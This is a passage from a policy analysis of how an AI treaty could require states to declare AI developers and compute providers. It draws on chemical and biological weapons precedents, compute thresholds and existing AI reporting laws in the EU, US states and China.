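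Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW inspectors in. The OPCW had information that more than 100 locations, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, might have had a role in the programme. From March 2025 its teams visited over 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed scientists who had worked on the weapons. Samples from corroded barrels buried in the soil contained a chemical warfare agent, and a second set of samples contained another. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

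In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. In late November its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members there had been "important progress", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

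Nobody yet knows how much Assad left out. The OPCW said in May that at least four of the locations its teams had visited might qualify for declaration. If the same proportion, roughly one in five, held for the other 100 locations, Syria would have omitted about 20 sites, compared with the 26 it declared. This estimate is very rough because inspectors presumably went to the most promising places first, some visits may have been to declared sites, and the OPCW had not finished analysing what it found. OPCW (2026) describes a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions, which should eventually give a better estimate.

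Syria's case seems especially relevant to a list of AI actors. Inspectors recognised that its declaration was incomplete long before they could say what was missing. For more than a decade, their checks showed that Syria's account was false but did not lead them to the bombs. To find those, they needed access, documents and former insiders, which they got because the government changed.

Even a cooperative government can submit an incomplete list. Syria's new authorities inherited the declaration from people who had hidden or destroyed records. They reported a site with 75 undeclared cylinders to the OPCW, then had to open an investigation because the cylinders had disappeared. A new government that took over a secret AI programme would face the same problem, and it might be worse because training logs are easier to get rid of than chemical containers.

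The search has also been expensive. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that late payments by members, particularly the US, have left the OPCW short of money. It also reports that Dallafior warned in October that the OPCW might have to cut back core activities, including deployments to Syria. An AI treaty body would need enough money to sustain a long dispute over a bad declaration.

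### Voluntary forms for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have exchanged information through annual forms known as confidence-building measures. The forms cover the most secure laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past offensive work since 1946. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes similar contents for its own reports, but its partial list does not mention past offensive work.

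The laboratory form is probably the best existing model for an entry in an AI actor declaration. It covers the facility's name and address, the public or private organisation responsible for it, the work done there and who funds that work, including whether the defence ministry does. The biodefence form records the share of the programme's funds that goes to companies, universities and other contractors. Adapted to AI, these items would do much to show which nominally private developers work for a government.

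Many governments don't fill in the forms. Those for the previous calendar year are due by 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* tells states that a late submission is much better than none. For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members took part each year. Participation rose in the early 2020s, but only to around half or somewhat more. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, mentions a lack of analysis, restricted access to many of the reports, and doubts about whether the submissions are complete and accurate. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page lists which states have submitted, but the public can read a state's report only if that state consents.

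The forms also change slowly. A speaker at a United Nations meeting in August 2025 said that they were last changed in 2011, and only in very minor ways. That was before biologists began to use CRISPR, now the standard method of gene editing. An AI form that went as long without revision would be of little use, because one written in 2011 would probably not have asked about language models.

Governments disagree about whether voluntary measures like these are worth expanding. Some regard them as a distraction from formal verification, while others think they could test ideas for it, according to a CBW Events report on the August 2025 meeting. A working group set up in 2022 was still examining transparency at its ninth session in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The forms help the governments that complete them, because the officials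 who collect the information learn about their own country's laboratories. That is a decent reason for an AI treaty to start with voluntary lists, but not to stop there, since a government with something to hide can decline to take part.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly broke it. It set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty. Officially this was a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medical products, and it did make some. Its main purpose was to develop weapons from diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox, with money and direction from the military. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of institutes and factories.

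The cover was convincing because making vaccines and making weapons involve much of the same work. Both a plague vaccine and a plague weapon, for example, require growing plague bacteria. From outside, the buildings looked like those of a large pharmaceutical company with unusually strict security.

Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited several of the sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied any offensive work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the US in 1992 and gave a much fuller account. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the offensive programme had existed.

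It is hard to see how a list of actors would have exposed Biopreparat. The Soviet government could have declared each institute's correct name, address and number of employees, and described its work as vaccine research. Each statement would have been at least partly true. The question about military funding would have been more awkward, but the government answering it would have been the same one that created the cover.

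A government could hide military work behind civilian work even more easily with AI. Biopreparat needed equipment that a vaccine maker does not, to turn bacteria into a powder that would survive in a bomb. A general-purpose model may need no separate production line to become useful to an army, and the same engineers can train it on the same chips. A state could also give a real company a secret contract instead of setting up a front company. The company would go on selling its chatbot, and its entry in the declaration would be accurate but omit the secret work.

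### What carries over to AI

The nuclear test for government research, under which any one of four links to the state is enough, would work well in an AI treaty. It would cover a contractor that runs a national laboratory with public money, because funding alone is enough. It would also have covered Biopreparat, however it described itself. But the words "specifically authorized" would need care. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, inspectors approve large training runs in advance, and governments might well add their own permits. Any private developer with a permit for a particular run would then arguably be doing government-authorised work, which the state would have to declare in full. Negotiators may like that result, but they should choose it deliberately. They should also say whether a tax credit or a small research grant counts as funding.

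The softer duty for private research would be a mistake for large AI developers. It is tolerable in the nuclear field because governments have run or paid for nearly all the work that could lead to a bomb, so the firm duty covers most of the relevant work. In AI the leading actors are private companies, and the same division would apply the firm duty to the defence ministry's laboratory and the softer one to OpenAI or Alibaba. These companies are easy to find, and a government that has promised to restrain them could hardly claim that it didn't know about them. The chemical system is a better model for them, with a fixed threshold and a domestic law that makes the company report. The softer duty, to make "every reasonable effort", could still be sensible for small groups and individuals that have no licence, no large cloud bill and no contact with officials.

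Chemical companies are also used to declaring figures they consider commercially sensitive. An AI developer that objected to publishing the exact size of its largest training run could report a range to the treaty body, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The three-year rule would keep a developer on the list through a quiet period, and the five-day rule would cover work that a company planned after filing its annual form. Without the five-day rule, an annual form would be too slow for training runs, although it is frequent enough for facts such as a developer's parent company.

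The stocktake does not carry over, because AI work leaves no controlled material. Negotiators could try to account for computing instead. A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents can do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If it declares training runs that add up to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 8 × 10²⁵ is unaccounted for. Inspectors may still find uranium that is missing from a stocktake, but the missing computation has already been done, and the developer can say that it was used to answer customers' questions. The calculation also covers only declared chips, so a developer with undeclared ones can exceed the total as easily as Iraq enriched uranium outside its declared accounts.

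The Protocol's rules on research without nuclear material are a closer match for AI, because under them states already declare work that involves no material for inspectors to measure. But a team that has perfected its centrifuge still has to enrich uranium to make a weapon, which gives inspectors another chance to catch it. An AI developer that has finished training already has the dangerous product and can copy it onto a few disks.

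## Setting the threshold for who must be listed

A treaty that requires states to declare everyone engaged in large-scale AI work has to define both "large-scale" and "engaged in". The Chemical Weapons Convention could set its thresholds by weight because a tonne of phosgene is equally poisonous from year to year, but AI has no unit that stable. Negotiators could measure the computation in an actor's training runs, the chips it uses, the money it spends or earns, or what its models can do, and each measure would produce a different list of actors.

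### Thresholds already in use

Most existing rules base their thresholds on computation. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law SB 53 covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and has further rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ operations, along with a separate threshold for chip clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets the lowest thresholds.

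| Rule | Measure | Line |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Size of a training run | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ |
| MIRI draft | Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| MIRI draft | Capacity of a chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents |
| EU AI Act | Total training computation of a model | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | Total training computation of a model, then the developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations, then $500 million a year |
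| US executive order (revoked) | Total training computation of a model | 10²⁶ operations |
| US executive order (revoked) | Capacity of a cluster in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents |

These lines are very far apart. Sixteen H100s at full speed reach MIRI's monitoring line in about a week:

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they need about 18 days. The MIRI draft also gives 7.3 days, but it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. On those assumptions the same chips take two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation they take five. A small group could therefore cross the lower FLOP threshold without owning enough chips to declare, but it would need years to cross the upper one.

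A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A treaty must also specify how to count operations at different precisions. Otherwise a developer could argue that an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one, and so halve its total. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting all the operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

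### The size of a training run

A threshold based on training runs covers the developers of the largest new models. Counts of known models from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, give a rough idea of how many developers that would be. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 models each. The table below divides the model counts at the other thresholds by that average to estimate the number of developers. The count at 10²⁴ comes from the MIRI draft, and those at 10²³ and for 2027 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025).

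| Line | Known models | Rough number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 in May 2025 | 118 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 | 18 to 36 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 in mid-2025, with 22 uncertain cases | 12 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 in mid-2025 | 2 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 30 projected for the start of 2027 | 11 |

The 2027 projection is uncertain. Epoch AI's more extreme scenarios give about 10 and 80 models, which would mean 4 to 29 developers. The lower thresholds probably cover more developers than the table suggests, because small developers tend to have fewer models each. All these figures also exclude unannounced models, including any from secret government work.

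In mid-2025, an actor declaration that used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have listed Aramco, the Saudi oil company, but not DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers. The MIRI draft puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 model at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers can check fairly easily whether they are over a threshold. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called a similar criterion straightforward for companies to assess. Outsiders find it harder. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's test scores. In tests on models whose computation was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, which would put the model above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴,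 which is below it. A foreign government could probably show that an undeclared model was ten times over the threshold, but not that it was slightly over.

### Chips, money and capabilities

Under a capacity test, a state would list any actor with more than a certain number of chips. This would catch a developer that does many medium-sized training runs, or that spends most of its computing on experiments. It would also catch companies that train nothing and only use models to answer customers' questions, and it would miss anyone who needs few chips.

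The test has to count the chips an actor uses, whether or not it owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware, so a test based on ownership would list the companies they rent it from, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and could miss both developers. The test also has to add up the chips an actor uses across all its sites. The revoked US order tested each cluster separately, so a developer could have stayed below the threshold by splitting its chips among several clusters.

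Capacity is easier to check from outside than the size of a run, because chips need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on what companies disclose about their power use. These are still rough. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among its businesses. That uncertainty hardly affects whether to list DeepMind, which would be far above any plausible threshold, but similar uncertainty would matter for an actor that reported 900 chips when the threshold was 1,000.

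Revenue is a poor guide to who does large-scale AI work, although money is the most familiar measure and accountants already audit it. A revenue test misses government laboratories and any start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. It is reasonable for SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment explains aims to cover the largest developers while sparing smaller companies, because revenue shows who can afford the paperwork. The exact figure was also partly political. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

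Spending on computing would be better, since it also covers the start-up. At the MIRI draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million and 100,000 cost about $3 billion. However, the same money buys more computing each year, and a state that gives free chips to its favoured laboratory could report almost no spending. Spending records are probably most useful as a check on the number of chips.

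A threshold based on measured capability comes closest to a treaty's purpose. The EU's rule is essentially a capability test, since 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption of high capability and the Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Such a test could catch DeepSeek, or a small team with a much better method. But it works only on a model that already exists and that somebody has handed over for testing. The result depends on which tests the examiners choose and how hard they try to get the best out of the model, and a developer that wants to stay off the list has a strong reason not to help. Two governments may never settle a disagreement about whether a model is dangerous, whereas they can at least recount chips if they disagree about the number.

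### How a fixed line goes out of date

A fixed threshold on training computation becomes outdated as developers spend more, which is a reason to raise it, and as their methods improve, which is a reason to lower it.

A fixed threshold covers more developers as spending grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In 2023, developers released over 40 models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, up from two in 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Negotiators would have to keep raising the threshold to limit the list to the leading developers.

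The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, so developers can later train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. The MIRI draft's figure, a threefold reduction each year, is the lowest of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), which go up to sixtyfold. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same capability.

Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and the leading developers' compute grows fivefold each year. After two years, a threshold that tracked the leaders would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A threshold that tracked a fixed level of capability would fall as algorithms improved. At the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 200 times lower than the threshold that tracked the leaders. At the fastest estimate, it would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP.

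Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast is that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That is convenient for officials, but somebody has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. A developer could also drop off the list because a rival had pulled ahead, even though its own models were as dangerous as before. If the treaty's purpose is to find dangerous work, it is better to err toward a longer list by keeping the threshold fixed or lowering it.

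Someone must also have the power to change the threshold quickly. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds, and a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens more models were about to cross the threshold. In California, a state department sends the legislature recommendations on the definitions every year. If every treaty member had to ratify a new threshold, changing it would presumably take longer than in the EU or California.

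The MIRI draft has the best answer to this. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China approved it. This power could be useful because progress is uneven. The draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. It also says its 16-chip threshold may have to fall to eight. The website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes 16 as twice the limit the book called clearly safe.

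### Work that happens outside the training run

The size of a training run is becoming a weaker guide to who should be listed, even with an up-to-date threshold, because developers are doing more of the important computing outside that run.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Producing the attempts can take a lot of computing, but a developer might count only the computing used in steps that change the model's parameters. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run. An actor declaration should do the same, and state that the computing used to produce attempts counts toward the threshold.

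Synthetic data creates a similar gap. A developer can have a large model write millions of worked examples and then train a smaller model on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this kind of copying, called distillation, may give developers comparable models that stay below the thresholds. The smaller model's training total would not include the computing used to write the examples or train the large model.

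Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts. None of the EU, US and UK thresholds that the paper compares covers this use of computing.

AI systems that do AI research weaken the link further. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of a model to propose and test better training methods without any single experiment coming near a threshold. The resulting method could make the final run small too. Human researchers already work a bit like this. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on research and experiments rather than final training runs. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation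 in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate new methods. Those experiments still need chips, so a measure of total capacity would pick up much of the work that a measure of single runs misses.

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that no other measure is available before training begins. The MIRI draft describes direct limits on capabilities as preferable, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The developer does know roughly how much computing it has booked. Ansari, who wants regulators to look well beyond training, still considers the thresholds a useful first filter.

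The reply is convincing for a rule that stops dangerous runs before they start, but less so for an actor declaration. The organisations it lists will still exist after a run has finished, and another can be added if a test shows that its model is surprisingly capable. The threshold has to be a number that companies can calculate without much argument, and total computing over a year meets that need just as well as the size of the largest run.

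### A possible test

One workable rule would be to list any actor that, over the past year, used more than 1,000 H100-equivalents on average for AI work of any kind and also did more than 10²³ FLOP of training. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s can do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would occupy them for about four months, so a developer like DeepSeek would probably exceed the threshold once its experiments were counted too.

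The training condition excludes banks and hospitals that only run other companies' models. It is deliberately low (1,000 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in about three days) because it only has to separate those who train models from those who don't. The capacity condition covers all AI work because a developer could otherwise avoid being listed by describing its research as customer service.

The list might include one or two hundred developers worldwide, though this is only a rough guess from the 2025 counts. The treaty body should also be able to ask a state to add an actor whose models prove unusually capable, as the European Commission can with individual models. This would help with small teams only after someone had noticed them.

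### Who counts as engaged in the work

Developers belong on the list. SB 53 defines a developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. This wording would also work well in a treaty because it covers a developer whose training run is unfinished or has failed, and arguably a ministry that orders a model and leaves the engineering to others.

All companies under common control should count as one developer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their operations to avoid the revenue threshold. A company could similarly avoid a capacity test by splitting its chips among subsidiaries, such as ten with 900 chips each.

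If a contractor trains a model for a client, a treaty could add the contractor's computing to the client's total. This would follow EU guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that they count further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The contractor should also have its own entry if its work for all clients together exceeds the threshold, because it would then have the staff and experience to train a large model for anyone who pays. Firms that label data or install cooling equipment lack that ability and can stay off the list.

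Compute providers should be listed too, even if they train no models. They know who rents large numbers of chips and for how long, and Ansari describes proposals for them to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. Their records would help to check what developers declare. The threshold for providers should also be 1,000 H100-equivalents, but without the training condition, since a smaller provider could not host a listed developer by itself. Resellers that own no chips should count the capacity they rent out.

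Most funders should not have entries of their own. A pension fund with shares in Google does not do large-scale AI work, and listing every investor would make the developers hard to find. But a developer's entry should name anyone who controls the developer or pays for most of its computing. A funder that decides what to train, or receives the finished model, has initiated the training and should be listed as a developer.

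Under the EU guidelines, a firm that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training computation, as *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2025) explains. Few current modifications are likely to be that large, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation.

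A fraction of the original model's training compute is a poor threshold for an actor list because it rises with the compute used to train that model. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's threshold is a third of that, or 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a firm could use 10²⁶ FLOP to modify the model and still fall below it. If the firm could not be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That is about 50 times lower for the same model.

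California, by contrast, counts all the computation in a model's history, including later modifications, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Read literally, this might make a firm a frontier developer if it briefly fine-tunes a very large model. An actor declaration would work better if it counted only the modifier's own computing and applied the same threshold to it as to everyone else. Thousands of firms and hobbyists would then stay off the list, including a few who use little computing to strip the safety training out of a powerful model. Those few may well be dangerous, but a list that included all these firms and hobbyists would be too long for anyone to check.

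## Obliging companies to report

A government can put a company on its declaration only if it knows what the company does, and it will usually have to ask. It therefore needs a law that requires the company to answer truthfully. It also needs permission to share the answer with foreign governments, because under most reporting laws, governments promise companies not to share their answers this way.

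Some existing AI reporting laws come fairly close to producing a list of actors, though none was written for a treaty. The last row of the table describes a US federal rule that was proposed in 2024 but never finished.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | How fast | Highest penalty | List of actors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the European Commission | That the model meets the condition, with evidence | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | List of models |
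| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Safety incidents; large developers also summarise the risks of internal use | 15 days for incidents; summaries usually every three months | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | 72 hours for incidents; statement before operating in the state | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement | Yes, of large developers |
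| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency management agency | Much the same as in New York | 72 hours for incidents; statement from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, in the agency's files |
| China's filing rules | Providers of certain public services, to the Cyberspace Administration | The service, its algorithm and a self-assessment | Ten working days after launch for algorithms; in practice before launch for generative AI | 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules | Yes, of public services and their providers |
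| US federal rule (proposed) | Developers and owners of large chip clusters, to the Commerce Department | Training runs and clusters, including planned ones | Every quarter | $10,000 and a year in prison | Yes, but confidential |

### The EU's list of models

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers book computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and confidential business information. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty began, the Commission does not appear to have published the list.

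A published list of models would probably reveal most of the actors, because each model has a provider. But whether a model is listed depends on risk as well as scale. A provider can argue that its model crosses the computing threshold without posing a systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the model stays off the list. The provider of a listed model can also ask the Commission to reassess it after six months. A declaration of actors would have to include the developer in both cases.

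The duty applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this summer's changes to the law keep that rule. The EU's list would therefore include American and Chinese companies, and might include few European ones. It would be a poor draft of Europe's own declaration but useful for checking other countries' declarations, because European officials would know if the US left out a company that had notified the Commission.

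The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office can ask a provider for technical documentation, which must cover the computing used in training, so the EU could learn the scale of a provider's work as well as its name. However, the Commission holds the notifications, and would have to share them before France or Germany could use them in a national declaration.

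### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model. Large developers, whose revenue exceeds the state's limit, must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to register. With time, an official could compile a list of them from companies' websites and from the summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, but could not tell from that list whether a company that ignored the law was missing.

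The state's own publications will not help much, because the annual reports on safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services will produce from January 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it must first consider trade secrets and national security.

New York's law comes closest to an actor declaration. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). From 1 January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The contents appear in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026):

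- the company's name and every other name it does business under
- its main address and each of its offices in New York
- its owners (anyone with at least 5% of a private company, or at least 50% of a listed one)
- for a private company, anyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years
- three people whom officials can contact

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. This section of the law takes effect in January, so the state is unlikely to publish the list before then.

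An actor declaration needs four facts: name, seat, kind of work and scale. New York's form fully covers only the name. It gives a main address, which may not be the legal seat, and it shows the kind of work and the scale only by implication, since every company on the list must have trained or started to train a very large model. But the ownership section is excellent, because listing five years of former owners would make it much harder for a developer to disappear by selling itself to a new company. The state can also prescribe the form and its contents, so it could arguably add a question about total computing without new legislation.

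The list will be short. Epoch AI's projection suggested that about 11 developers worldwide would have crossed the law's computing threshold by the start of 2027, and the revenue test will remove some of them. Under the threshold suggested earlier for a treaty, the list would include perhaps one or two hundred developers.

The consequences for a company that doesn't register are less clear. A penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company on the list. The Attorney General can seek far larger penalties from a large developer that fails to submit a required document, and the disclosure statement is arguably one of those documents. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*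 (2026) reports that the Attorney General, Letitia James, has since announced an AI enforcement unit.

Illinois followed in July. From 1 January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. The agency will therefore have a list of large developers, whether or not it publishes one. It will also receive regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

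Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law differs from the other two mainly in requiring annual independent audits. The audits could eventually be more useful to a treaty than the disclosure statements, because an auditor sees records that a registration office does not. But the audit and framework duties do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

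For a treaty, the US would need to combine the three states' records. New York may already send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would be an inexpensive start, but it would only combine what the states already collect, and none of them asks a developer for its total computing.

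### China's filing system

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file details of certain algorithms. The duty covers recommendation services, such as news feeds and video apps, that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, a provider must file its name, the algorithm's type and use, and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In August 2023, new rules extended the system to generative AI services for the public, which also need a security assessment.

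The regulator publishes both sets of filings. Each entry on the generative AI list gives the model or service, the company behind it, its province and the date. By the end of 2024 China had listed 302 services, probably more names than any American state will publish for years.

These names would need a lot of sorting. The system is meant to control what the public sees and has no computing threshold, so a minor customer-service chatbot may appear beside DeepSeek. The 2023 rules also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train the country's largest model for its own use without filing anything under those rules. China's government would probably know about such a laboratory through its other powers over companies, but foreign governments could not learn of it from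 the published filings.

### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

The US federal government once had a better basis for an actor declaration than any law now in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies that were developing or planning very large models report on their training, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. The order therefore covered both developers and compute providers, which the state laws and the AI Act do not.

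Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. One section lets the government collect information from companies, and Commerce has long used it to survey shipyards, chipmakers and other suppliers. Biden applied this power to AI. Commerce sent developers a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

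The rule would have worked in two steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would have notified Commerce of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months.
2. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

A company that had reported once and then stopped large-scale work would have had to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had stopped. This is a good way to keep a developer on the list between models, and it resembles the three-year rule for chemical plants. Commerce's rule would also have applied to individuals and to American companies' foreign branches. The department expected it to cover no more than 15 companies.

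The department never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He could do this without a vote in Congress or a court ruling on whether the order was lawful. A court might have ruled against the government anyway, since critics argued that Biden had stretched a law about military supplies to regulate commercial software.

Companies' duty to report ended in a day, but the government still has the survey power, and a future president could use it again. A treaty partner would want a duty that is harder to revoke. A new president can't revoke a statute by signature, so Congress could create such a duty by passing an implementing law, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even then, an administration that disliked the treaty could leave the responsible office understaffed and stop prosecuting companies that failed to report.

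The Defense Production Act would also have complicated the declaration itself. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not disclose its survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The government would have to stretch that exception to cover a declaration sent to China.

### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

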